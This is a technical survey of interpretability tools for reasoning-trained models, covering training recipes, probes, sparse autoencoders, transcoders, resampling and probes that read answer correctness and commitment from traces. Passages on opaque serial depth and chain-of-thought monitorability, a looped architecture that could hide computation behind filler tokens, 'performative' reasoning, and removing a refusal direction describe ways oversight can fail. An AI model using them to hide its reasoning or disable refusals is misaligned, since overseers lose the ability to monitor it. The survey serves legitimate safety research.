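# Interpretability Methods for Long Reasoning Traces and Reasoning-Trained Models

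## Reasoning models and the tools for looking inside them

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working at length before it answers. This working is called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, and on a hard mathematics problem it often runs to thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). Reasoning models do much better than ordinary language models on mathematics, programming and science questions.

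Interpretability is the study of what a neural network has learned and why it behaves as it does. Its mechanistic branch examines the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Most of the tools are older than reasoning models. The history of the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) places the heyday of the probe, a small classifier that reads a property from activations, between 2016 and 2019. Sparse autoencoders, which split an activation into more recognisable parts, reached models with billions of parameters by mid-2024. DeepSeek-R1, the open reasoning model behind much of the research described here, appeared in January 2025. Researchers therefore tried existing tools on a kind of model that the tools' inventors mostly did not have in mind. It is still unclear how much these tools can explain of a computation thousands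 of tokens long.

### How a transformer writes text

Almost all of these models are transformers. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. One run of that calculation is a forward pass.

The pass begins with a lookup: each token gets a vector, a list of numbers (1,536 of them in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba). The vector then goes up through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (a small feedforward network), and each part adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it. The running total at a token position is the residual stream. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the update at position $i$ and layer $l$ in two steps, which come out as follows if one leaves aside some rescaling:

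$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(x_1^{l-1}, \dots, x_i^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}^l(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

Each component adds its output to the same running vector, so the last vector in the stack is the sum of the original embedding and every component's output. This makes interpretability easier because researchers can measure how much any single component contributed.

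Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has many attention heads, and each head computes three things from the residual stream: a query at the current position, and a key and a value at every position up to and including it. The head compares the query with each key and turns the matches into weights that sum to one. It then adds up the values in those proportions:

$$\text{Attn}^{h}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

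Here the $W$ matrices are learned weights and $d_h$ is the size of the head's vectors. The MLP, by contrast, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to get a list of neuron activations, and multiplies this list by a second matrix to get back to the original size. Each neuron responds to a pattern in its input and adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by the strength of its response.

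After the last layer, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the vector into one score per vocabulary token, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The program draws a token at random from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Two settings control the draw. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so a value below 1 favours the likelier tokens. Top-p keeps only the most likely tokens, using the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, which are typical values. With such settings, the same question produces a different trace each time, and sometimes a different answer.

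An earlier position never attends to a later one, so its keys and values stay the same however long the text grows. The software stores them in a key-value cache, so a new token needs only its own computation plus attention over the cache. A new position receives information from earlier computation only through this cache and the sampled token. (A few experimental models pass a continuous vector from step to step instead of a sampled token, which researchers call latent reasoning.) A researcher with a finished trace can also feed the whole text through the model in one parallel run, called a teacher-forced pass, and recover the activations at every token without generating anything.

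### How developers make a reasoning model

The best-documented training recipe comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) took DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained only to predict text, and trained it further by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A rule-based checker compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known result and runs code against test cases. The model earns an accuracy reward for a correct result and a format reward for putting its reasoning between designated tags, but neither reward depends on the quality of the reasoning.

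For each question the model writes 16 attempts, and the training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), scores each attempt against the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Suppose all 16 attempts follow the format and four reach the right answer, which earns a reward of 1. The mean accuracy reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the four correct traces more likely and those of the other twelve less likely. Other terms in the formula limit how far one update can move the model and how far the model can drift from a reference copy. Every token in a trace shares that trace's single score, so the training signal doesn't show which step led to the reward, and researchers have to work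 that out afterwards.

This stage produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its traces grew longer without anyone asking for longer ones. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent early on and rose sharply after step 8,000.

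R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek used a longer training pipeline for the released DeepSeek-R1. Annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's traces in a conversational first-person style, and a language model produced more in the same style. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on several thousand of these traces, then applied reinforcement learning, a larger round of fine-tuning, and a final round of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-AI attributes the traces' vivid style, which can sound like a person thinking aloud, mainly to its own engineering choices. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the combination of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as the dominant recipe for reasoning models.

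A much cheaper way to make a reasoning model is to fine-tune an existing model on another model's traces. DeepSeek did this with about 800,000 examples from the R1 pipeline, roughly three quarters of them reasoning problems with correct traces, and fine-tuned six smaller open models for two to three passes over the data. Four of the resulting R1-Distill models start from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family (1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and two from Meta's Llama family (8 and 70 billion). They are called distilled reasoning models because they learned to predict the next token of another model's traces. DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning to them after this fine-tuning. QwQ-32B, from Alibaba's Qwen team, is a useful contrast because it is the same size as the largest Qwen distillation but learned through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards instead of from R1's traces.

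A distilled model may write "Wait" because the text it was trained to imitate had "Wait" at similar points, whereas in R1-Zero the habit spread because traces containing it tended to earn reward. Both models might end up with the same internal mechanism, but that needs testing, and an experimental result from one does not automatically hold for the other.

Much of the published work nevertheless uses distilled models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, which run on hardware that a university group can afford. Bogdan and colleagues studied R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which has 48 layers and produced traces averaging 4,208 tokens on their problems. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues built their catalogue of reasoning steps from four distilled models in this size range and QwQ-32B, which is not distilled. *Reasoning Theater* (2026)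 covers larger models, the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B. Nearly every tool below requires open weights because it needs access to the model's activations, which a company that sells its model only as a service does not provide.

### Tools that read or change an activation

Researchers developed each of the following tools mainly on short prompts. A classic test case is a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the goal is to explain why the model predicts "Mary" next. Bogdan and colleagues point out that traditional methods often focus on a single forward pass. In the formulas below, $h$ is the residual stream vector at one layer and one token.

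A linear probe takes a set of activations with labels and learns a direction $w$ and an offset $b$ that separate the labels. For a new activation it returns a probability:

$$p(\text{label} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. To build a sentiment probe, one runs positive and negative sentences through the model, collects $h$ for each, fits $w$ and $b$, and measures accuracy on sentences held back from the fitting. High accuracy means that the information is there to read. It does not mean that the model uses it, as Ferrando and colleagues stress, and a sufficiently flexible probe can learn the task by itself and get credit for knowledge that the model lacks. One common check is to train the same probe on scrambled labels and see how well it does there.

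The logit lens needs no training at all. It takes an activation from the middle of the stack and applies the model's own unembedding matrix to it, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}(W_U h)$$

The output is a ranked list of tokens for each layer. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", one could check at which layer "Paris" first reaches the top of the list. In some models the intermediate lists are gibberish, because training doesn't force the middle layers to use the same coordinates as the last one. The tuned lens, a later variant, corrects for this by fitting a small transformation for each layer.

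To make a steering vector by difference of means, a researcher needs two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, say harmful and harmless requests. The vector is the average activation on set $A$ minus the average on set $B$, and steering adds some multiple of it while the model generates:

$$v = \text{mean}_A(h) - \text{mean}_B(h), \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

The researcher gets a direction and text from the altered model to compare with the original model's text. Ferrando and colleagues describe a well-known case in which Arditi and colleagues extracted a harmful-versus-harmless vector from chat models and removed that direction from every component's output, after which the models stopped refusing harmful requests. Unlike probing, steering is an intervention, so a change in the text is evidence that the direction has some causal effect. The researcher has to choose the size of $\alpha$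 by judgement, and a large enough value will damage the text whatever the vector means.

Activation patching asks about a component that is already there. It takes two prompts, a target $x$ and a source $\tilde{x}$, runs the model on the source and saves the output of one component $c$, such as an attention head or an MLP layer. It then runs the model on the target with the saved output pasted in, and measures how far the prediction moves:

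$$\text{effect}(c) = \text{diff}\big(f(x),\; f(x \mid c \leftarrow c(\tilde{x}))\big)$$

In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, the model predicts "Italy" on the target prompt, and patching in a single MLP output from the source run changes the prediction to "France". Each patch measures the effect of one component, so a full map requires a forward pass for every component tested. A gradient-based approximation scores all of them with two forward passes and one backward pass, but it is less accurate. Later components sometimes compensate for a patch, so a component may contribute to the prediction even when patching it has little effect.

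### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

All four of these tools require the researcher to choose a label, a vocabulary token, a contrast or a pair of prompts beforehand. Sparse dictionaries are an attempt to derive the categories from the activations instead. Individual neurons are poor candidates for these categories because many respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction and relying on few being active at once.

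A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo this. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list $f$ of feature activations, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds $h$ as a weighted sum of learned directions, the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

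$$\text{loss} = \|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The first part of the loss penalizes poor reconstruction. The second, the sparsity penalty, penalizes total feature activation, and $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two. The average number of non-zero features per token, written $L_0$, measures sparsity. A TopK autoencoder drops the penalty and fixes that number directly by keeping only the $k$ largest features. The user gets a short list of active features for each token, then has to work out what each one means, usually by reading the texts that activate it most. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) mentions one favorable case in which a single feature tracked whether a sentence was grammatically acceptable more accurately than the dataset's official labels.

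Such cases are the exception. According to the same review, when researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the reconstructions of a 16-million-feature autoencoder, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of its compute. The features an autoencoder learns also depend on its training text. Autoencoders trained on ordinary pretraining data generally lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat data had them. Autoencoders trained on pretraining data would probably also lack good features for the vocabulary of reasoning traces.

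An SAE describes what an activation contains at one place in the network and leaves out how the next layer computes with it. Transcoders address that gap for the MLP layers. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, kept almost the same architecture and changed the target. The transcoder takes the MLP's input $x$ and learns to predict the MLP's output:

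$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\text{loss} = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

It returns a list of active features and an imitation of the layer's output that can stand in for the real thing. The gain is in how features connect. At a given token, the direct contribution of feature $i$ in an earlier layer to feature $j$ in a later one is

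$$z_i \,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

where $d_i$ is the direction that feature $i$ writes and $e_j$ the direction that feature $j$ reads. The dot product depends only on the weights, so it holds for every input, and only $z_i$ changes from prompt to prompt. The same trick works on the vocabulary. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues computed which tokens would activate it most and got "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski": the endings of European surnames, mostly Polish ones. They had not looked at a single example text.

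Their largest model had 1.4 billion parameters. Dictionaries have since grown, and the transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 features per layer. That paper uses per-layer transcoders, each of which imitates one MLP. Cross-layer transcoders have features that contribute to the outputs of all later MLPs. An attribution graph is made up of chains of these contributions, traced back from one predicted token.

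Recent work casts some doubt on whether transcoders find anything that the neurons did not already offer. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that in late layers around half of the active features closely matched a single MLP neuron in both input and output. They also built an alternative without a learned dictionary, which keeps only the most active neurons and fits one linear correction to their output. It preserved the model's predictions better than the transcoders did. Transcoders still reconstructed the MLP's output more accurately and were far better at detecting rare, specific patterns such as a particular two-word phrase. The chosen transcoder feature was active on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the chosen neuron in almost none. However, the features that match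 no neuron mostly differ from one training run to the next, so a circuit drawn through them may partly depend on the random seed.

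## Why a long trace is harder to explain than one forward pass

The tools described so far explain how a network gets from a fixed input to its next token. A reasoning model takes thousands of such steps to reach an answer, and each new step starts from a token that the program has just drawn at random. Slides for *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) list five reasons why this is difficult to interpret: serial depth, randomness, discreteness, non-differentiability and the choice of a unit of analysis. Nanda gives most of the same list in a footnote in *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025) and concludes that many existing methods need a major rethink. Nanda also supervised *Thought Branches*, so both sources reflect one group's view. But the first four difficulties follow directly from how a transformer generates text, and readers can check each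 one.

### Serial depth

Within one forward pass, information never moves back down the stack of layers. In R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, no chain of dependent steps inside a single pass can therefore be longer than the model's 48 layers, however long the prompt is. Sampling lifts that limit because the drawn token goes back in at the first layer. The traces that Bogdan and colleagues studied average 4,208 tokens, so the longest possible chain behind the last token is

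$$48 \text{ layers} \times 4{,}208 \text{ passes} = 201{,}984 \text{ layers}.$$

This figure of about 202,000 is an upper limit, and the model may use much less. Bogdan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which researchers deleted or rewrote many sentences of a trace with little loss of accuracy. But some problems need depth because each step can't begin until the previous one has finished. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that writing out intermediate steps lets a transformer do serial computation that it otherwise couldn't, especially when it has few layers.

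Attribution graphs are hard to apply to long traces because each one explains a single predicted token. A graph for token 4,000 can show that token 3,000 contributed to it, but not why the model produced token 3,000. That requires a second graph, which leads back to earlier tokens that need graphs of their own. The logit lens has a similar problem. Applied at token 500, it shows candidates for token 501, but the final answer is still about 3,700 forward passes ahead and may not exist in the activations yet.

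### What sampling does to the tools

A forward pass is deterministic, so if a researcher patches one activation and the prediction changes, the patch caused the change. Two sampled traces from the same prompt differ before anyone touches anything. In the *Thought Branches* paper, Macar and colleagues (2025) asked the model Qwen3-8B whether to interview a job candidate. On eight prompts that they picked because the answers varied, it answered yes in 46.3% of runs on average. Suppose someone now adds a steering vector and wants to know whether that rate has moved. With $n$ runs, the standard error of the measured rate is

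$$\sqrt{\frac{0.463 \times 0.537}{n}},$$

or about 22 percentage points for five runs and 5 points for a hundred. Macar and colleagues complain that most interpretability work either ignores this randomness or averages over a handful of runs, which they consider too few for causal claims.

Sampling creates a separate problem because it turns probabilities into a single discrete token. Within a forward pass, contributions add up in the residual stream, and a slightly larger contribution usually changes the probabilities only slightly. If a steering vector raises the probability of "Wait" from 0.40 to 0.45, and the runs with and without the vector use the same random number, the vector changes whether "Wait" appears in only 5% of cases. In the other 95%, the visible text continues as before. When the token does change, the rest of the trace may be completely different. An intervention therefore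 often has no visible effect and occasionally has a huge one. The additive formulas behind steering and transcoder circuits can't predict either outcome because they stop at the logits.

The jump in sampling each token also blocks gradients. A gradient measures how an output responds to a tiny change in an activation, but a tiny change almost never alters which token is sampled, so the derivative through sampling is zero nearly everywhere and undefined where the token changes. This rules out the gradient shortcut for activation patching, so a researcher who wants to know what affects the final answer has to patch the attention and MLP outputs one at a time. An average trace has about 404,000 of them (2 × 48 × 4,208), and each patch needs many sampled continuations. The *expected* outcome over many traces does have a gradient, which reinforcement learning estimates, but the estimates are noisy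 and require many sampled traces.

### What a finished trace can explain

There is a good reply to much of this. Once a trace exists, its tokens are no longer random. A teacher-forced pass recovers the activations at every position, and because attention is differentiable, a gradient can run from the final answer back to any earlier token. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) treats each generated token as a classification over the vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. Any attribution method for classifiers then applies. For a longer output $y$, *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses the summed log-probability as the quantity to explain:

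$$\text{SLP}(x, y) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This is a single number, and an attribution method can divide the credit for it among the tokens of the input $x$. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) presents a comparable method for use inside the trace. The method, AttriCoT, splits a single trace into units and estimates how much each unit affects the log-probability of later ones. The number of forward passes it needs grows only linearly with the number of units. Across five datasets and four reasoning models, its attributions matched the models' behaviour under perturbation better than those of alternative methods.

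So it is too strong to say that single-pass tools fail on long traces. Probes, lenses and sparse autoencoders run on any position of a finished text. But they explain how the model processed *this* text. They leave out why these tokens came up instead of others, and what the others would have led to. The probability that a model gives answer $a$ to question $x$ is a sum over every trace $r$ it might write:

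$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, r)$$

A fixed-trace analysis explains one very small term of that sum. Even if every token in a 4,208-token trace had a probability of 0.8, the probability of getting exactly that trace would be about $10^{-408}$. Nobody can list all the traces, and Macar and colleagues accept that fully specifying the distribution is intractable, so they sample from it instead.

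The two kinds of explanation can differ on which sentences matter. In the job-candidate experiment, the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" was followed by a final "no" 99% of the time. A method that works on the fixed text would probably attribute much of the answer to that sentence, since the model can copy its answer from it. Yet Macar and colleagues found that its causal effect was minuscule because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer. Indirect influence causes a related problem. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) notes that an earlier token can affect the answer directly or through the tokens generated in between, but a teacher-forced gradient holds those later tokens fixed. If a planning sentence mattered because it led the model to write out a calculation, the gradient misses that part of its influence, though some newer methods try to recover it from the finished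 trace.

Macar and colleagues call a single trace fundamentally inadequate for interpreting a reasoning model. That seems right for claims about what causes a model's decisions, but less convincing for narrower questions about the trace itself, such as whether the activations at token 2,000 already encode the answer or where the arithmetic went wrong in a particular failure.

### Text as a narrow, readable channel

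Another objection is that sampling also helps the researcher. At each position of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the residual stream holds 5,120 numbers of 16 bits each, or 81,920 bits. The sampled token is chosen from roughly 152,000 options, so it carries about 17 bits at most. The key-value cache carries far more than that between positions, but only upwards through the layers. Information can return from the top layer to the bottom only through the sampled token, which a person can read.

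Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn this into a measurement. They treat the whole generation as one large circuit of simple operations with at most two inputs each, and mark certain nodes as interpretable, in this case the tokens. For each interpretable node $u$, let $f^u$ be the function that computes it from other interpretable nodes. Opaque serial depth is then

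$$\max_u \text{Depth}(f^u), \qquad \text{Depth}(f) = \min_{C \text{ computing } f}\; \max_{\text{paths } P \text{ in } C} \text{length}(P).$$

In words, it is the longest run of dependent operations that the model can perform without passing through readable text. The minimum is taken over circuits of limited size, to exclude a giant lookup table. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually infeasible, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues compute upper bounds from the network's own operations. Adding $n$ numbers counts as $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ steps because pairs can be added in parallel. A toy network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output has a depth of 9: two steps in the first layer (multiply, ReLU), four in the second (multiply, two rounds of addition, ReLU) and three at the output. The upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models range from 4,490 for the smallest to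 11,662 for the largest.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of size $d$ and a sequence of $S$ tokens:

$$L \cdot \big(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\big)$$

For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B at 4,208 tokens, the depth of a single pass is 48 × (52 + 13 + 17) = 3,936. The whole generation has the same depth because the tokens of the trace count as readable. If they did not, its depth would be over 16 million. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight model that reasons in text with a depth above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years.

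A low depth is less reassuring than it sounds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a readable node is a snapshot of part of the computation, and that a series of snapshots need not reveal the algorithm. Depth also doesn't measure how much a model computes in parallel. Sheffield and colleagues judge readability by how developers built and trained the model, so a trace still counts as readable even if training has garbled it. They reason that the model first learned its tokens from human text and that, because sampling isn't differentiable, no gradient runs back through a sampled token to reshape it into a private code.

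The bound also depends on the architecture. Models that pass continuous vectors between steps are not subject to it, and some designs that run each token through the same layers several times might not be either. *Recurrent KV-Cache Sharing May Undermine the Bounded-Depth Argument* (MBaert, 2026) describes a looped model that overwrites cache slots from early loops with the results of later ones. Later tokens can then read those results at an early loop, so the hidden chain grows with the length of the text, even if the visible tokens are filler. Outsiders have little information about closed models. OpenAI says that the computation graph of GPT-6 Astra is less than twice as deep as GPT-4's. Astra's reasoning is also substantially harder to monitor than that of OpenAI's earlier models, and Sheffield and colleagues consider the cause unclear.

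Randomness is also useful, because a researcher can fix a trace up to some sentence and let the model continue from there repeatedly. Each continuation, like the original ending, is a draw from the model's own distribution, so a resampled sentence is one the model could plausibly have written. A single forward pass has no natural alternatives, so the researcher has to construct one, as in activation patching, and this can put the network into a state it would never reach by itself. Macar and colleagues call resampling an on-policy intervention and report that models ignore or overwrite sentences written by a person more often than resampled ones. They also move part of a trace from one prompt to another, which they describe as the counterpart of activation patching.

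Resampling compares outcomes, so it only works on problems where they vary. For this reason, Bogdan and colleagues ran the model ten times on each of 1,000 mathematics problems and kept ten that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Removing an idea from a trace is also difficult, because a model often restates it a few sentences later, much as later components in a single forward pass can compensate for a patched one.

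### Tokens, sentences or paragraphs

All of these experiments need a unit to remove, replace or label. The architecture provides candidates within a forward pass, such as layers, heads and neurons, but only tokens within a trace.

Tokens are a precise unit of analysis because the model samples one at a time, and a single "Wait" can redirect everything after it. *Token Level Forking Paths in Reasoning Traces*, an informal blog post, looks at a few traces resampled at this level. But most tokens mean little alone, and a 4,208-token trace has nearly 8.9 million possible links from an earlier token to a later one it may have influenced. The same traces average 144 sentences, so mapping influence between sentences instead reduces the number of possible links to about 10,300.

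Bogdan and colleagues chose sentences as the unit partly for this reason and partly because a sentence often makes a single claim. Sentences also tend to match the steps that a language model picks out when asked to divide a trace. A trace has fewer paragraphs than sentences, but a paragraph is more likely to combine several steps.

A sentence in a trace sometimes has more than one function. In one trace from Bogdan and colleagues, the model has been using a shortcut to count binary digits and then writes, "Alternatively, maybe I can calculate the value of 66666₁₆ in decimal". This sentence abandons one approach and proposes another. The paper's labelling instructions allow a sentence to have several functions, but the analysis puts each sentence in one category, so a probe trained on these labels learns from examples that are partly wrong. Probes and sparse autoencoders also work on one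 token's activation at a time, so researchers have to choose whether to represent a sentence by its last token or by an average over its tokens. In an average over 29 tokens, a feature that is active on only two of them nearly disappears.

*Global CoT Analysis*, a study of up to 1,000 traces per prompt, tried splitting sentences that contain several ideas into single ideas. The researchers grouped similar pieces across traces and used the groups to predict how often a partial trace would end in a correct answer. Splitting by idea worked about as well as splitting by sentence, but the test traces averaged only 316 tokens, so the result is little evidence about traces ten times as long. The researchers also tried a much larger unit, the strategy. For example, a model might solve a quadratic equation by factoring, completing the square or using the formula, and traces that used the same method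 would count as the same solution even if their wording differed.

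## Probes that read correctness and commitment during reasoning

Of all the single-pass tools, a probe is the easiest to carry over to a long trace, because it runs on any activation. The harder part is deciding what it should predict. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 15, and a model gets 12 halfway through, rejects it and later settles on 15. At the halfway point a probe could try to predict

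- whether the current answer is correct (it isn't),
- which answer the model will finally give (15),
- whether the model will solve the problem (it will), or
- how far the reasoning has progressed (to a provisional guess, with the final one still to come).

Each of these needs different labels, and a probe's success at reading one is weak evidence about the others, though papers tend to describe them all as something the model "knows".

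Most studies score their probes by AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1.

### Whether the current answer is correct

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, divided reasoning traces into chunks that each contained an intermediate answer. They split each trace into paragraphs at blank lines and started a new chunk at any paragraph containing a phrase such as "wait", "double-check" or "alternatively". Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted any answer from each chunk and compared it with the known solution. They then merged chunks without an answer into the nearest chunk that had one. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, R1-Distill-Llama-8B produced six or seven chunks per problem.

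The probe reads the last layer's activation at the last token of a chunk. Zhang and colleagues allowed it one hidden layer, but their hyperparameter search often selected none, which makes the probe linear. They trained a separate probe for each combination of model and dataset. The models were five distilled reasoning models and QwQ-32B, and the datasets were three sets of mathematics problems and KnowLogic, a set of logic puzzles.

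They also checked calibration. If a probe is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 answers that it scores at 0.8 are correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap between score and frequency, and on the probes' own datasets it ranged from 0.01 to 0.14. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the results within and across datasets were as follows, with AUROC first and calibration error second:

| Trained on | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
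|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 / 0.05 | 0.80 / 0.08 | 0.69 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.83 / 0.04 | 0.84 / 0.03 | 0.76 / 0.28 | 0.63 / 0.08 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 / 0.17 | 0.74 / 0.19 | 0.81 / 0.31 | 0.67 / 0.07 |

The ranking of answers transfers better than the calibration does. A probe trained on MATH still orders AIME answers fairly well, but its scores are off by 28 percentage points on average, so a threshold chosen on MATH would mean something else on AIME. (The AIME test set has only 30 problems.)

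Some of the correctness signal is present before the model writes the answer. A probe trained to predict whether the coming answer would be correct was 65% accurate ten percent of the way through a chunk, compared with 79% at its peak. These accuracies are hard to interpret because about 77% of this model's intermediate answers on MATH were correct anyway.

Zhang and colleagues then used the probe for early exit. They accepted the first answer in each trace that scored above a threshold and discarded the rest. With R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, a threshold of 0.85 saved 24% of the tokens and gave 88.2% accuracy, against 88.6% for full traces. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19% with no loss of accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of answers gave 82.5% accuracy, against 87.4% for the probe with a similar number of tokens.

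### Which answer the model will give

In *Reasoning Theater*, the researchers predicted the model's final choice on multiple-choice questions, right or wrong, from any point in the trace. A linear probe on DeepSeek-R1 nearly failed at this. Averaged over all positions, its accuracy was 31.85%, and chance is about 28%. An attention probe reached 87.98%. It looks at all the tokens so far and learns which ones to weight. In its simplest form, with a learned query vector $q$,

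$$a_t = \text{softmax}_t(q \cdot h_t), \qquad z = \sum_{t \le T} a_t h_t, \qquad p(\text{answer}) = \text{softmax}(Wz + b).$$

The researchers trained it on prefixes of random length so that it would work anywhere in a trace. Zhang and colleagues read activations just after the model had stated an answer, so the linear probe's failure doesn't contradict their results. At an arbitrary token, the model may be in the middle of a multiplication, and that token's activation may not contain the answer.

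The researchers also trained the attention probe on random labels to check that it wasn't working out the answer by itself, and it scored 28.24%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if the labels are random for each question, no probe, however powerful, can predict them on new questions.

The main finding is that the attention probe's advantage over a language model reading the text depended on the benchmark. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probe was accurate from the first steps of the trace, while the language model could not name the coming answer until much later. On GPQA-Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, both accuracies started low and rose together. For DeepSeek-R1, the slopes of the two accuracies over the trace differed by 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS 120B, the contrast between benchmarks was milder,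 with differences of 0.435 and 0.227. The researchers call the MMLU-Redux pattern performative reasoning, meaning that the model goes on deliberating in text after its answer is already decodable.

"Performative" may be too strong a word. The monitoring model was instructed not to solve the question itself and to abstain unless the text leaned towards an option, so part of the gap comes from the instructions. An early favourite can also change. On one question about Python, the probe reached 90% confidence in the answer that was right for Python 2, but both the text and the probe switched after the trace turned to Python 3. Traces in which the probe stayed above 90% throughout (215 of 522) had fewer than half as many reversals and realizations per step as the others, 0.020 against 0.045. Reversals and realizations in the text therefore give some information about the model's uncertainty,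 although neither a shift in the probe nor a reversal in the text consistently came first.

The attention probe can also be used for early exit, with its prediction taken as the final answer. On MMLU, stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence kept 97% of the original performance with 68% fewer tokens. On GPQA, an 80% threshold also kept 97% of the original performance and used 50% fewer tokens. The probe used on GPQA was trained only on MMLU questions.

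### When the answer stops changing

Progress is harder to label than correctness. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, define it by how settled the answer is. They cut a trace after each sentence, forced the model to answer at once (a technique that a later section takes up), and recorded the answer and its probability $p_i$. With $p_0$ for no reasoning and $p_n$ for the full trace, they set a threshold halfway between the two. Below it, the model has no guess. Above it, the model has a mid-guess if the forced answer differs from the final one, and a final guess if it matches. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest jump:

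$$i^* = \arg\max_i \,(p_i - p_{i-1}).$$

On MATH problems with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest, which suggests that the answer often arrives in a single sentence. The comparison is needed because every trace has a largest jump. The position of that jump depended mostly on the model. It came after 13–23% of the trace in Gemma 4 and after 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b. These figures describe only problems on which reasoning helped, because Scalena and colleagues dropped traces in which reasoning added little confidence or the model was right without it.

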